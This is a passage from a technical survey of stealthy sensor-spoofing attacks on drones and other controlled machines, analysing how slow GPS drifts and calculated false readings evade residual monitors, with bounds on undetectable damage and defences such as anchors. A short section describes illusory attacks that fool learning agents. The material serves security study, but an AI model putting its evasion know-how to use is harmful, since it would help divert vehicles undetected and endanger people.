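CUSUM on squared residuals has the same weakness. With $b = 1.1$, the half-metre shift raises the average of $z_k$ from 1 to 1.25, so the sum climbs by 0.15 per reading until it reaches the threshold. But a shift of less than 0.32 metres raises the average by less than 0.1, so the sum has no upward trend. Designers can avoid the problem by running a CUSUM on the residual itself, once for each direction.

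An attacker can counter the 10-second average by moving the false position more slowly. At 0.05 metres per second, the false position shifts the residual by 0.05 metres. That is half a standard deviation of the average, just as 0.5 metres was half a standard deviation of a single reading, so the alarm rate is again 0.27%. The estimate still moves 3 metres a minute, which is enough to put a drone on the wrong side of a fence.

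| Test, set to 0.1% false alarms | Readings it uses | Alarms with a 0.5 m shift | Alarms with a 0.05 m shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | The current one | 0.27% | 0.1% |
| Windowed chi-squared | The last 100 | About 9% | About 0.1% |
| CUSUM on squares, $b = 1.1$ | All since the sum was last zero | The sum climbs until it sets off an alarm | No upward trend |
| Average of the residuals | The last 100 | 96% | 0.27% |

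A longer average would also expose the slower drift, but late. For a shift $\mu$ to equal five standard deviations of the noise in the average, the average needs $n = (5\sigma/\mu)^2$ readings. With $\mu = 0.5$ metres, that is 100 readings, and the estimate moves 5 metres in that time. With $\mu = 0.05$ metres, it is 10,000 readings, or about 17 minutes, and the estimate moves 50 metres. A slower attack therefore moves the estimate further before the evidence is equally strong, provided the flight lasts long enough.

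Long averages also pick up drift that no attacker caused. According to PX4's documentation, the readings of a barometer held at constant altitude drift with the weather and the sensor's own temperature. A monitor that treats every lasting offset of a few centimetres as an attack will therefore raise false alarms.

### What an autopilot's gate is for

The gates in drone autopilots are chi-squared tests on single readings, so they miss the same attacks as the test in the top row of the table. A user in the PX4 forum thread *EKF2 Innovation Rejection* discusses a gate set at five standard deviations. The half-metre shift would reach a tenth of that threshold.

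A gate's purpose, unlike an alarm's, is to keep a single absurd reading out of the estimate, and it does that well. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* includes a log from a real flight on which outside interference, probably from a powerful radio tower, made the GPS report wrong positions and speeds. Both residuals rose above 0.8 of their limit, and the vehicle soon switched to landing. A crude spoofer would probably produce a similar log.

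Designers can't make the gate very strict, because the prediction may be wrong rather than the reading. The forum user asked what happens if the filter's estimate drifts by more than five standard deviations, so that valid GPS readings fail the test. According to the reply, repeated rejections increase the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty, which widens the gate until the readings pass. This is sensible if the receiver is right, but like PX4's position reset, it also lets in a false position that persists long enough.

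Ordinary engineering problems can also lead engineers to loosen these checks. When vibration makes the height estimate diverge, PX4's documentation recommends better mounting first, but it also suggests doubling the width of the height sensor's gate and raising the accelerometer noise assumed by the filter. It warns that such changes make the filter more vulnerable to errors in the other sensors, including GPS glitches.

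PX4 has one check for slow drift. Before the filter starts to use a receiver, the drift in a stationary vehicle's reported position must be below 0.1 metres per second over 10 seconds. The check works only while the vehicle is stationary, so it does not protect against an attack that starts in flight.

The simple drone above is in one respect harder to fool than a real one. Its filter estimates only position, so a steady drift leaves a permanent residual. PX4's filter also estimates velocity and the biases of the gyroscopes and accelerometers. If the false position moves at constant speed, such a filter soon includes that speed in its velocity estimate and predicts the next false position correctly, so the average residual returns to zero. The accelerometers don't reveal the error, because they read the same at any constant speed. Unless another sensor measures speed, the residuals give evidence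 of the attack only while the drift is starting or changing, so averaging them over even a very long time does little to help detect it.

### Attacks on vehicles with a monitor

Researchers have tested slow attacks on vehicles with an attack detector in addition to the autopilot's own gates. In *Out of Control* (2019), Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman attacked a real drone, a real rover and several simulated vehicles, and diverted a simulated drone by more than 100 metres on a 5-kilometre mission. They extended the work to eight vehicles in *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), three of them real: a 2-kilogram drone, a 150-gram drone and a rover.

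Two kinds of monitor guarded them. One used control invariants, which are relations that should always hold between a vehicle's inputs and its behaviour. Its designers fit a linear model to recorded missions:

$$x' = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx + Du$$

The model predicts the next state $x'$ and an output $y$, such as the roll angle, from the current state $x$ and input $u$. The monitor adds up the absolute difference between predicted and actual output over a fixed window and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. One published setting allows 91 degrees of accumulated roll error in 2.6 seconds. That total is a sum over many readings, so the error at any moment is much smaller. The other monitor applies the same kind of threshold and window to the residuals of a Kalman filter.

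Both monitors add up prediction errors over a window of time, then reset the total to zero when the next window starts. An attacker can therefore stay just under the limit in every window while the displacement carries over from one to the next.

Dash and colleagues tried three attacks:

- They added false data to the GPS and gyroscope readings, in amounts that kept the accumulated error below the threshold. On missions of 35 to 50 metres, this moved the vehicles between 6 and 15 metres off course, depending on the vehicle and the monitor.
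- They delayed gyroscope readings for periods shorter than the monitor's window. This did not divert the vehicles, but it lengthened missions by 30% to 68%.
- They saved larger false values for the moment when a drone changed from one flight mode to another, for example from cruising to landing. Real drones crashed in 8 of 15 missions and simulated ones in 24 of 30. The lightest drone crashed most often of the real ones, in four missions out of five.

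The paper used simulation for longer distances. The false-data attack moved a drone more than 100 metres off course over 5 kilometres, and 160 metres when it targeted the position and attitude controllers together. The paper describes the deviation as growing almost linearly with distance, but it cannot have grown in proportion, because 11 metres over 50 metres would become more than a kilometre over 5 kilometres. The deviation was by far the largest share of the distance flown on the short missions.

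The thresholds were this loose because the models predicted poorly. On one mission of the heavier drone, the control-invariant model matched the real output only in the middle phases. On another mission, the Kalman filter's predictions matched only in the first and last phases. Dash and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the autopilot's controllers, which adjust their settings in flight while the monitor's model stays fixed. During mode changes, the prediction could be off by up to 14 degrees even without an attack. A fixed threshold must tolerate the largest of these errors at all times, so an attacker can use that tolerance even in calm, level flight.

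The results table supports this explanation. In all nine combinations of vehicle and autopilot, the Kalman-filter monitor had the lower threshold, and the false-data attack achieved the smaller deviation against it. In a simulated rover test with a much tighter published threshold, 2.5 degrees of steering-rate error over 4.2 seconds, the deviation on a 50-metre mission fell to 4 metres.

Two features of the study by Dash and colleagues favoured the attacker. First, it assumed someone who could read the vehicle's control signals and replace software libraries on board, which is software intrusion, well beyond spoofing. With that access, data from five to seven missions were enough to reconstruct the monitor's model. Someone with only a transmitter would have to infer the control signals and the model from outside the vehicle. Second, the team itself worked out which thresholds the monitors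 could practically use, so the figures describe a plausible defence rather than one a manufacturer had tuned and shipped. Even so, some attacks failed. When the false values pushed a drone too far, its hardware fail-safe ended the mission and landed it.

### How much harm can a detector let through?

A detection rate depends on which attacks the tester happened to try. A better measure, which Urbina and colleagues proposed in 2016, is the worst harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm, at a given false-alarm rate. A detector that misses many attacks may still be good if none of them does much harm.

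Murguia and Ruths calculate this worst case for what they call zero-alarm attacks. They assume an attacker who knows the system, the filter and the detector, sees every true measurement and can replace all of them. This attacker can replace the natural noise in the residual with the largest constant value that the test accepts.

For the drone with the 3.29-metre threshold, an attacker can hold the residual at 3.29 metres on every reading and move the estimate 197 metres in a minute without an alarm. Under the windowed test with 100 readings, the largest constant residual is $\sqrt{149/100} \approx 1.2$ metres, which moves the estimate 73 metres a minute. CUSUM with $b = 1.1$ allows $\sqrt{1.1} \approx 1.05$ metres, or 63 metres a minute. The alarm on the 10-second average, which keeps the direction of the residuals, allows 0.33 metres, or 20 metres a minute. All four tests raise false alarms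 equally often, but the first allows about ten times as much movement as the last.

The gap between the chi-squared test and CUSUM agrees with the general result of Murguia and Ruths. An attack that never triggers an alarm can hold the normalized squared residual at $\alpha$ under the chi-squared test, but only at $b$ under CUSUM, which is usually much smaller. But $b$ can't be lower than the average squared residual from ordinary noise, so a CUSUM on squared residuals will always miss a constant residual of one standard deviation, however well the designer tunes it.

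An attacker could also put all the error the test allows in a window into one large false reading and leave the other 99 alone. Tunga and colleagues observed that a steady attack does the most harm, though they left the proof for later. In the drone's case, the test limits the sum of the squared errors, but the estimate moves with their plain sum, which is largest for a given sum of squares when all the errors are equal. A single error of 12.2 metres moves the estimate 1.2 metres, while a steady error of 1.2 metres moves it 12.2 metres over the same window.

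How far the error can go in the end depends on the machine. For a single quantity, the bound that Murguia and Ruths derive comes down to

$$|e| \le \frac{K\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}}{1 - F}$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for an error that levels off, with $F$ as the fraction that survives each step if nobody intervenes. Murguia and Ruths used a chemical reactor as their example, and a reactor that gets too warm loses some of the excess heat by itself. With $F = 0.9$ and the other numbers as before, the error cannot exceed 3.3 metres. But a drone three metres out of place has no tendency to drift back, so its $F$ is 1 and the bound disappears. A detector can then limit how fast the attacker moves the estimate, but the attacker can eventually move it any distance.

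The zero-alarm condition is also stricter than necessary, because every detector raises some false alarms. An attacker could trigger alarms at the usual rate without standing out. Tunga and colleagues report that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large errors unless the operator adds other checks. A reading that trips the alarm can be wrong by any amount, because a count of alarms doesn't measure how far off each reading was. Autopilot gates prevent this by discarding the reading.

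The most extreme of these worst cases are easy to catch with a different test. A constant residual of 3.29 metres has no noise, and its sign never changes. Ordinary residuals are as often negative as positive, so the chance of ten in a row with the same sign is 1 in 512. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) presents a detector that ignores the size of the residuals and looks for non-random patterns in their signs. In the paper's examples, it detects a persistent attack and an alternating attack, both of which CUSUM misses.

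An attacker who expects a sign test can add a small shift to the sensor readings and leave their natural noise in place. A shift of 0.5 metres makes 69% of residuals positive, which the test can detect within 100 readings. A shift of 0.05 metres makes only 52% positive, which 100 readings cannot distinguish from an even split between positive and negative. Each extra test catches some of the faster attacks but misses slower ones.

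### Better models of the vehicle

If loose thresholds come from poor models, a better model should help. SAVIOR, a later detector for drones and ground vehicles, predicts motion from a more accurate physical description of the vehicle. Dash and colleagues also recommend more accurate models, along with thresholds that change with the flight mode, so that they could be tight in level flight and looser during landing. They suggest varying the window length too, so that an attacker cannot time delays to fit inside it.

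The gain is real but limited. The variance of the residual has two parts:

$$\Sigma = CPC^{\mathsf T} + R$$

$P$ is the uncertainty of the predicted state, $C$ converts it into the units of the measurement, and $R$ is the sensor noise. A better model reduces only the term containing $P$. This can make a great difference when the model is the main source of error, as in the Dash experiments. For a drone with an ordinary satellite receiver, much of the residual is receiver noise. A better model of the motors and airframe can't remove that noise, so there is still room for a slow drift.

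### A filter designed to keep the evidence

Another approach is to stop the estimator from following the attack so closely. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, study attacks that add a constant bias to some of a system's sensors. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence data give, on average, for telling one probability distribution from another. If an attack shifts the average residual to $\bar r$ and leaves the noise unchanged, the divergence at one moment is

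$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar r^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bar r$$

For the drone's half-metre shift, this is 0.125. Dong and Teixeira consider all attacks that do a given amount of damage and look for the filter gain that maximizes $D$ against the one that is hardest to detect.

The Kalman filter is provably the best choice at the instant an attack begins. After that it does worse, because it is designed to rely on its sensors and absorbs the bias into its estimate. The test case was a simulated building with six rooms, four of them air-conditioned, and three of its five temperature sensors were under attack. With the Kalman filter, the worst-case attack pushed the test value over the threshold at the start, but the value soon dropped back and stayed below. A random attack that disturbed the estimate by a similar amount kept the value above the threshold throughout.

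A system with one state and one sensor shows what the gain does. If the state keeps a fraction $a$ of its value from one step to the next and the filter gain is $L$, the share of a constant bias that remains visible in the residual is

$$\frac{1-a}{1-a+L}$$

With $a = 0.8$, 40% of the bias remains visible at a gain of 0.3, and 80% at a gain of 0.05. But the lower gain makes the estimate less accurate and its residuals noisier, so the best choice is a compromise. The building's controller has its own estimator, so the detector's gain does not have to work well for controlling the rooms.

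In a harder test, the attacker introduced the bias gradually and controlled four of the five sensors. Dong and Teixeira set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The Kalman filter took 43.7 samples on average to detect the attack, compared with 25.0 for the filter designed for lasting biases and 29.2 for a version designed for the first step after the attack begins. The new filter's probability of detection also rose faster than that of the other methods tested, including a neural network trained to predict normal behaviour.

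The new filter is more sensitive than the Kalman filter to errors in the model of the building. When the true system differed from the model by 10%, the new filter's false-alarm rate rose from 0.50% to 0.67%, while the Kalman filter's was 0.54%. At 15%, the rates were 1.32% and 0.60%. At 20%, they were 8.0% and 4.0%, which made both filters hard to use. Dash and colleagues found model errors in drones during mode changes, which suggests that this sensitivity would matter on a robot.

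A more basic obstacle is that the design for lasting biases requires a system whose disturbances do not persist unchanged, so $a$ in the formula above must not equal 1. A warm room meets this condition because it cools towards its surroundings, but a robot's position does not, because a robot moved a metre to the left stays there. With $a = 1$, no part of a constant false offset remains visible in the residuals for any gain above zero. The estimate shifts by the offset, and the residuals look normal again.

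## Are there attacks that no detector can catch?

Each test described so far misses some attacks that another test would catch. To find out whether any detector could catch them all, control theorists measure how far the data under attack differ statistically from normal data, because even a perfect detector can use only that difference. An attack on the sensors alone nearly always leaves some trace, but on certain machines the attacker can make the trace as faint as desired and still move the machine any distance.

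### A choice between two hypotheses

A detector receives a sequence of readings and decides whether an attack is in progress. The readings follow their usual probability distribution $P$ when nothing is wrong and another distribution $Q$ during an attack. A detector that ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random 1% of the time has a 1% false-alarm rate and also catches 1% of attacks.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate at any time. They prove that this happens exactly when the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$ is zero, which means the attack leaves the distribution of the readings unchanged.

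Few attacks meet that standard, so the theory also needs degrees of stealth. Let a detector's advantage be its detection rate $p^D$ minus its false-alarm rate $p^F$. By a classical result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector compares how probable the readings are under each hypothesis. Its advantage equals the total variation distance between the distributions, which is half the area between their two curves. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, combine this with a known inequality between total variation and KL divergence:

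$$p^D - p^F \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(Q,P) \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}}$$

The right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$ whenever

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le \log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) builds its graded definition on this condition. An attack is $\varepsilon$-stealthy if no detector gains an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$, however long the attack lasts. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 11% of such attacks.

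Bai and colleagues had earlier used the same name and letter for something weaker. They consider detectors whose missed-detection rate stays below some fixed level. An attack is $\varepsilon$-stealthy in their sense if the false-alarm rate of such a detector can't fall faster than about $e^{-\varepsilon k}$ as the number of readings $k$ grows. This amounts to a limit on the average evidence per reading:

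$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \le \varepsilon$$

Under this definition, the total evidence of an attack can grow without limit, so a detector that runs long enough can eventually identify the attack with near certainty. Khazraei and Pajic limit the total evidence over all time, so running the detector longer doesn't help.

### How far the drone can drift

The drone from the previous section shows how much this difference matters. (Its figures are illustrative, not results from the studies.) Its residuals have a standard deviation of 1 metre, its filter gain is 0.1, and it receives 10 readings a second. If an attack shifts the average residual by $b$ metres, each reading adds $b^2/2$ to the KL divergence and moves the estimate by $0.1\,b$ metres, so the evidence per metre moved is $5b$. An attacker who makes the shift ten times smaller leaves a tenth as much evidence per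 metre but takes ten times as long to move the estimate the same distance.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Khazraei and Pajic's condition allows a total of about 0.01. An attacker who spreads this evenly over an hour (36,000 readings) can shift the average residual by 0.75 millimetres, which moves the estimate about 2.7 metres.

If the limit of 0.01 applies to each reading instead, the shift can be 14 centimetres, and the estimate moves about 510 metres in the hour. But the evidence also accumulates. After 100 seconds, when the drone would be 14 metres off course, the best detector could catch nearly 99% of such attacks with a false-alarm rate of just over 1%.

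The figure of 2.7 metres somewhat underestimates how far a stealthy attacker could move the estimate, because the condition on KL divergence is sufficient for stealth but not necessary. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses another inequality, which limits the detector's advantage to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or 7 percentage points here. The exact advantage for a constant shift in Gaussian noise is under 6 points. An attacker who accepted the full 10 points could move the estimate 4.8 metres.

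For a fixed total of evidence, this drone's displacement grows only with the square root of time. The attack in the previous section moved the estimate 30 metres in a minute. Under the 0.01 limit, moving it that far would take about five days, far longer than a drone's battery lasts. An attack on this drone can therefore escape every detector, but it would do little harm on a flight of ordinary length.

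### The most damage for a given amount of evidence

Bai and colleagues calculated the worst damage for a different kind of attacker, who replaces the commands to the motors and leaves the sensors alone. They measure damage by the mean squared error in the filter's prediction of the measured quantities, relative to the normal variance of the residual. For a system with one sensor, the attack can add at most $\bar\delta - 1$ to this error, where $\bar\delta$ is the larger solution of

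$$\bar\delta = 2\varepsilon + 1 + \log\bar\delta$$

and $\varepsilon$ is the evidence per reading. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the added error is 0.21 of the residual variance, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 3.5. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the damage only about tenfold, to 0.02, so a stealthier attacker gives up less damage than evidence. The limit is exact for systems in which suitable commands can produce any desired pattern of readings. In those systems, the best attack makes the residuals look like ordinary noise that is slightly too strong.

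At $\varepsilon = 0$ the added error is zero, so a strictly stealthy attacker of this kind can't degrade the estimate. The sensor readings are still genuine, so any extra error in the estimate appears in full as extra variance in the residuals. This no longer holds if the attacker falsifies the readings.

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) models an attacker who can push the system, falsify its readings, or do both. It measures detectability by the expected log-likelihood ratio, the average evidence available to a detector that has been given the exact attack to look for. For a steady shift, this measure gives the same $b^2/2$ per reading as in the drone example.

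In their linear systems, falsified readings alone always leave some trace. A push alone may leave none if it moves the system in a direction that no sensor measures, though Bai and colleagues exclude such systems by assumption. An attacker who does both can leave no trace if the false part of each reading cancels the push's effect on it. For example, an attacker could drag a drone five metres east and subtract five metres from every eastward position it measures. The readings are then exactly what they would have been without the attack, so no detector that relies on them can catch it. But this requires control of the machine's motion as well as its sensors, which is more than spoofing provides.

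Zhou and Hu show that the chi-squared test loses its ability to detect a steady bias as readings become more frequent. The bias does affect the likelihood, but a defender has to specify a candidate attack to calculate the likelihood. A defender who doesn't know the attack can first estimate it from the data. Zhou and Hu leave tests of their designs against that kind of detector to future work.

Their main result is a method for computing the attack that best trades off damage against the evidence it leaves. They tested it in simulation on a quantity that tends to return to zero, with 25,000 runs for each estimate. As they gave more weight to damage, the true value moved visibly away from zero while the controller's estimate hardly changed. Attacks made of random noise or a sine wave did less damage and were easier to detect. In another simulation, a defender learned each attack after it happened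 and adjusted the controller, and the attacker then recomputed the attack. With each round, the attacks grew larger and the system performed worse.

These simulations show that a calculated attack can be much more effective than an improvised one. They are weaker evidence about spoofing, because the designed attacks acted on the system directly as well as falsifying its readings, and the attacker knew its dynamics completely. Zhou and Hu describe sensor spoofing as typically cheaper than direct interference with the dynamics, but easier to detect.

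### Why instability helps the attacker

A very small amount of evidence can permit unlimited damage if the machine amplifies errors by itself. Khazraei and Pajic prove this for a broad class of machines that satisfy two conditions:

- With its controller running, the machine forgets small differences. Two copies that start slightly apart and meet the same disturbances converge exponentially.
- Without feedback, the machine amplifies small differences. Two copies that receive the same commands can end up any distance apart.

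An inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its lower end, satisfies both. A controller can keep it upright, but any small tilt grows unless corrected.

The attacker sends the controller readings from an imaginary copy of the machine that starts in a very slightly different state from the real one. The controller stabilises the copy, so the copy soon behaves almost exactly as the real machine would have without an attack. The readings therefore look normal apart from a slight discrepancy that fades. Meanwhile, the real machine receives commands calculated for the copy, and the gap between the two grows.

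Suppose the discrepancy in the readings starts at 1 millimetre and shrinks by 10% at each step, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The evidence from the readings then adds up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.1^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.081^2 + \dots\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.01}{1-0.81} \approx 0.026$$

however long the attack lasts. If the gap between the real machine and the copy grows by 5% a step, it reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. Halving the initial discrepancy cuts the evidence to a quarter and delays the attack by only about 14 steps. (Khazraei and Pajic omit the usual factor of one half from their evidence terms, which makes their bound more cautious.)

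The same drone arithmetic, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, shows how much depends on the machine. If a fraction $F$ of any displacement survives until the next reading, the greatest displacement after $n$ readings with a total evidence of $E$ is

$$e_{\max} = K\sqrt{2E\,\left(1 + F^2 + F^4 + \dots + F^{2(n-1)}\right)}$$

where $K = 0.1$ is the gain and $E \approx 0.01$.

| What a displacement does if nobody corrects it | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
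|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% per reading | 3 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Stays the same | 14 cm | 35 cm | 2.7 m |
| Grows by 1% per reading | 25 cm | 39 m | Until the machine hits something |

Khazraei and Pajic tested their attack on a simulated inverted pendulum with an extended Kalman filter and a chi-squared detector. The controller was supposed to keep the rod within 60 degrees of upright. Under attack the rod fell over, while the size of the residuals had the same distribution as it does without an attack. A better controller wouldn't have helped. In the study of camera-based control, Khazraei and colleagues find that a controller that settles faster makes stealthy attacks easier, because the initial discrepancy fades sooner.

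The attacker in these proofs knows the machine's equations, its true state and its commands, and can replace the reading of every sensor.

### False satellite positions alone

*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) considers an attack on drones that requires much less knowledge. The attacker has no model of the drone, its filter or its controller, and falsifies only the GPS position, using an offset that grows at a constant speed.

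As with the steady drift in the previous section, a filter that estimates velocity soon absorbs the false motion, and the IMU doesn't reveal it. The attack therefore leaves evidence only at the start. If small differences die out in the controlled drone, in the sense described above, the total evidence stays below a limit that depends on the square of the drift speed but not on how long the attack lasts, while the displacement grows in proportion to time. A slower drift leaves less evidence but takes longer to reach the same distance.

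This is much worse than the 2.7 metres an hour calculated for the simple drone. That drone's filter estimates only position, so evidence of the attack keeps accumulating.

Khazraei and colleagues simulated a drone flying around a square with 100-metre sides, reading its GPS five times a second and its IMU a thousand times a second. A false drift of 5 centimetres per second left the drone 10 metres from its intended endpoint. They set two detectors, a chi-squared test and a CUSUM test, to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Over 5,000 runs, both raised alarms about as often with the attack as without it.

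These two tests are a weak check of the claim, because both are known to miss slow drifts. The claim that no detector would do better depends on the theorem, and the study doesn't calculate the limit on evidence for the simulated drone. The proof's equations also leave out air resistance. A drifting drone moves through the air at a slightly different speed, which could affect its tilt and therefore its IMU readings, although a light breeze would do the same.

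### Cameras and learned agents

This kind of attack is harder to carry out against a camera, but the mathematics barely changes. In the camera study, Khazraei and colleagues consider a controller that steers using both images and ordinary sensors. The attacker replaces each image with the one the camera would have recorded from the imaginary copy's position. For a lane-keeping car, the attacker shifts the view sideways, slightly at first and then further as the car leaves its lane. The attacker doesn't need to limit how many pixels change, because the altered images are ordinary views of a road.

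An attacker who can accurately estimate the car's true state throughout the drive can make the attack as close to strictly stealthy as desired. Without that estimate, stealth depends on how well the controller normally performs, and it decreases as the attack does more damage. For linear systems, having the estimate makes no difference to how stealthy the attack can be.

Khazraei and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this by physical spoofing. They assume a software intrusion, in which the attacker changes the images inside the system through the camera's firmware, its driver or its connection to the controller. The result shows that plausible images aren't proof of safety, but not that a sticker or a projector could achieve the same effect.

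*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer et al., 2024) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Earlier attacks altered each observation to cause the greatest loss, without keeping the sequence of observations consistent. An agent might see a pole tilt left and then see it further right than physics allows. An illusory attack limits the KL divergence between the distributions of observation sequences with and without the attack. In the perfect case, an attacker who controls all the observations could show the agent a simulation that responds correctly to its actions. The agent would then act sensibly in the simulation while causing harm in the real world.

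Franzmeyer and colleagues trained such attacks on simulated control tasks. These attacks were significantly harder for automated detectors to catch than earlier ones. A study with human participants suggested that people also find them harder to detect, though it was too small to be conclusive. This fits the theory, because a person who sees only the falsified observations has no more information than an algorithm that sees them.

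### What the attacker must know

Khazraei and Pajic's general theorem assumes the attacker can calculate how the real machine and its imaginary copy diverge. For non-linear machines, their construction requires the machine's equations and its true state. For linear ones, the attacker needs only two matrices, one describing how the state evolves and the other how the sensors measure it. The GPS attack needs no model, because a constant drift is consistent with the motion of any drone. Patil and colleagues compute attacks on non-linear systems from repeated simulations, so they need an accurate simulator but not explicit equations.

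If the attacker's model is slightly wrong, it can leave a small mismatch in every reading. For the simple drone, a lasting bias of 1 centimetre would bring the total mismatch to its limit of 0.01 in 20 seconds. The attack would then no longer be stealthy in Khazraei and Pajic's sense, though it could still satisfy the limit per reading that Bai and colleagues use. Defenders can try to make the attacker's model wrong, for example by watermarking, which adds a secret variation to the robot's commands.

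### How precise the false signal must be

In the theorems on sensor attacks, a false reading is the true reading plus an offset that the attacker chooses exactly. But an attacker who replaces a drone's satellite signals has to reproduce the drone's real movement as well as the offset, so any error in tracking the drone enters the readings.

If these errors are random, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, they raise the variance of the simple drone's residuals by 1%. The evidence then passes 0.01 after about 40 seconds, even if the drone hasn't moved off course. The theorems that limit the total evidence no longer apply in this case, though a limit on the evidence per reading can still hold. In the continuous-time model of Patil and colleagues, a detector can recognise any change in the strength of the noise with certainty.

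A detector could use this evidence only if it knew the normal variance to better than 1%. The theory assumes it does, but a real monitor has to estimate the variance from flights in changing conditions. Imprecision is a bigger problem for cruder attacks, such as the electromagnetic interference that multiplied a fingertip's force readings by a widely varying factor. That interference was far less precise than these theorems require.

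### Which sensors the attacker must control

Khazraei and Pajic's main theorem assumes that the attacker controls every sensor. In a linear system, the attacker needs to control only the sensors that respond to the growing part of the motion. The GPS attack can leave the IMU alone because an IMU doesn't respond to constant speed, but the proof covers only drones whose other sensors don't respond to the drift either. A drone that measures its speed over the ground with a camera, or uses a radio beacon at a known place, doesn't meet this condition.

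A single untouched sensor can expose an attack that has built up slowly over an hour. After the simple drone has drifted 2.7 metres, one reading from an independent position sensor with the same 1-metre noise adds about 3.6 to the evidence, more than 300 times the allowance. This raises the best detector's advantage from at most 0.1 to about 0.8. The attacker no longer gains by going slowly when the drone has an absolute anchor, meaning a position reference that doesn't depend on the signal under attack, because the anchor measures the total displacement, however gradually it built up.

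### What kind of noise hides the attack

Stealth also depends on noise. Khazraei and Pajic point out that without noise, even the smallest false offset is detectable in theory. Their proof requires randomness in either the machine's motion or its sensors, and assumes it is Gaussian (follows a bell curve).

The bell curve matters because its smooth shape makes a small shift very hard to detect. Halving the shift cuts the evidence to a quarter, which is why the simple drone's attacker gains by going slowly. Other smooth distributions behave similarly for small shifts, though the exact figures differ, but noise with a sharp limit does not. Suppose the drone's residuals were spread evenly between −1.73 and +1.73 metres, which also gives a standard deviation of 1 metre. Any shift would then occasionally push a reading outside that range, and a single such reading would prove that something was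 wrong. On average, there would be about three of these readings for every metre the estimate moved, at any speed. To keep the best detector's advantage below 0.1, the attacker would have to move the estimate less than 4 centimetres in total, even over an hour.

The attack on unstable machines depends less on the shape of the noise. The discrepancies it creates shrink so quickly that it is unlikely ever to produce an impossible reading. A similar result should therefore hold for non-Gaussian noise, although the proof assumes Gaussian noise.

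Patil and colleagues warn that KL divergence may not measure stealth well when the detector has only limited data, such as when it must raise an alarm within seconds.

Real sensor noise also differs from the models in a way that usually favours the attacker. In the models, noise is independent from one reading to the next, but a barometer's natural drift is not, so averaging doesn't remove it. A detector that gets the height only from the barometer can't distinguish a false drift of a few centimetres a minute from the effect of a change in air pressure.

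## Do extra sensors and active tests expose a hidden attack?

A consistency check can detect an attack only if the attack disturbs the relationship being checked. Slow drifts pass residual monitors, which compare sensor readings with predictions, because the readings stay close to the predictions. A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't keep it in agreement with the first. To judge a check, we therefore need to know what it compares and whether an attacker can falsify the readings without disturbing that relationship.

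### A shift that all drones share

Drones in a formation can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with the distances implied by their satellite positions. The two sets of distances disagree if a spoofer shifts one drone's satellite position by ten metres, but they still match if the spoofer shifts every drone's position by ten metres in the same direction.

The proof takes one line. Let $z_i$ be the satellite position that drone $i$ reports and $d_{ij}$ the measured distance between drones $i$ and $j$. A check on the formation uses only the differences $z_i - z_j$ and the distances $d_{ij}$. If the attacker adds the same offset $c$ to every position, then

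$$(z_i + c) - (z_j + c) = z_i - z_j$$

The drones all respond by flying the same distance the opposite way, so the distances between them don't change either. The check receives the same inputs as it would without an attack, so no threshold or statistical method can make it detect the attack. The stealthy attacks in the previous section mostly had to start small or move slowly, but a sudden jump of 100 metres would pass this check if it were the same for every drone. Only the gate in each drone's autopilot would reject it.

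In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (August 2026), Park and Yoo tested this on simulated swarms, typically eight drones spaced five metres apart. They set each detector to raise a false alarm in 5% of attack-free flights, then shifted all the drones' satellite-derived positions together at a steady speed. One detector from the literature, which raises an alarm if no set of positions fits both the satellite readings and the measured distances, flagged one of 60 attacks (1.7%). A detector unaffected by the attack would flag three on average, and one or none about a fifth of the time, so the result is consistent with the proof.

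Park and Yoo also measured how well several detectors separate attacked flights from normal ones. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The second row shows results for a simplified version of the detector just described.

| What the detector compares | 2 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positions with measured distances, pair by pair | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
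| Satellite positions with the shape of the whole formation | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Satellite positions with absolute anchors on half the drones | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Satellite positions with anchors and measured distances together | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The drones' own residuals also contain evidence of an attack. Park and Yoo ran the real ArduPilot software on simulated drones and saved the residuals. The autopilot's built-in gate never raised an alarm, but a separate monitor that smoothed the raw residuals before applying a threshold detected all 20 attacks at each of four speeds from 2 to 20 centimetres per second.

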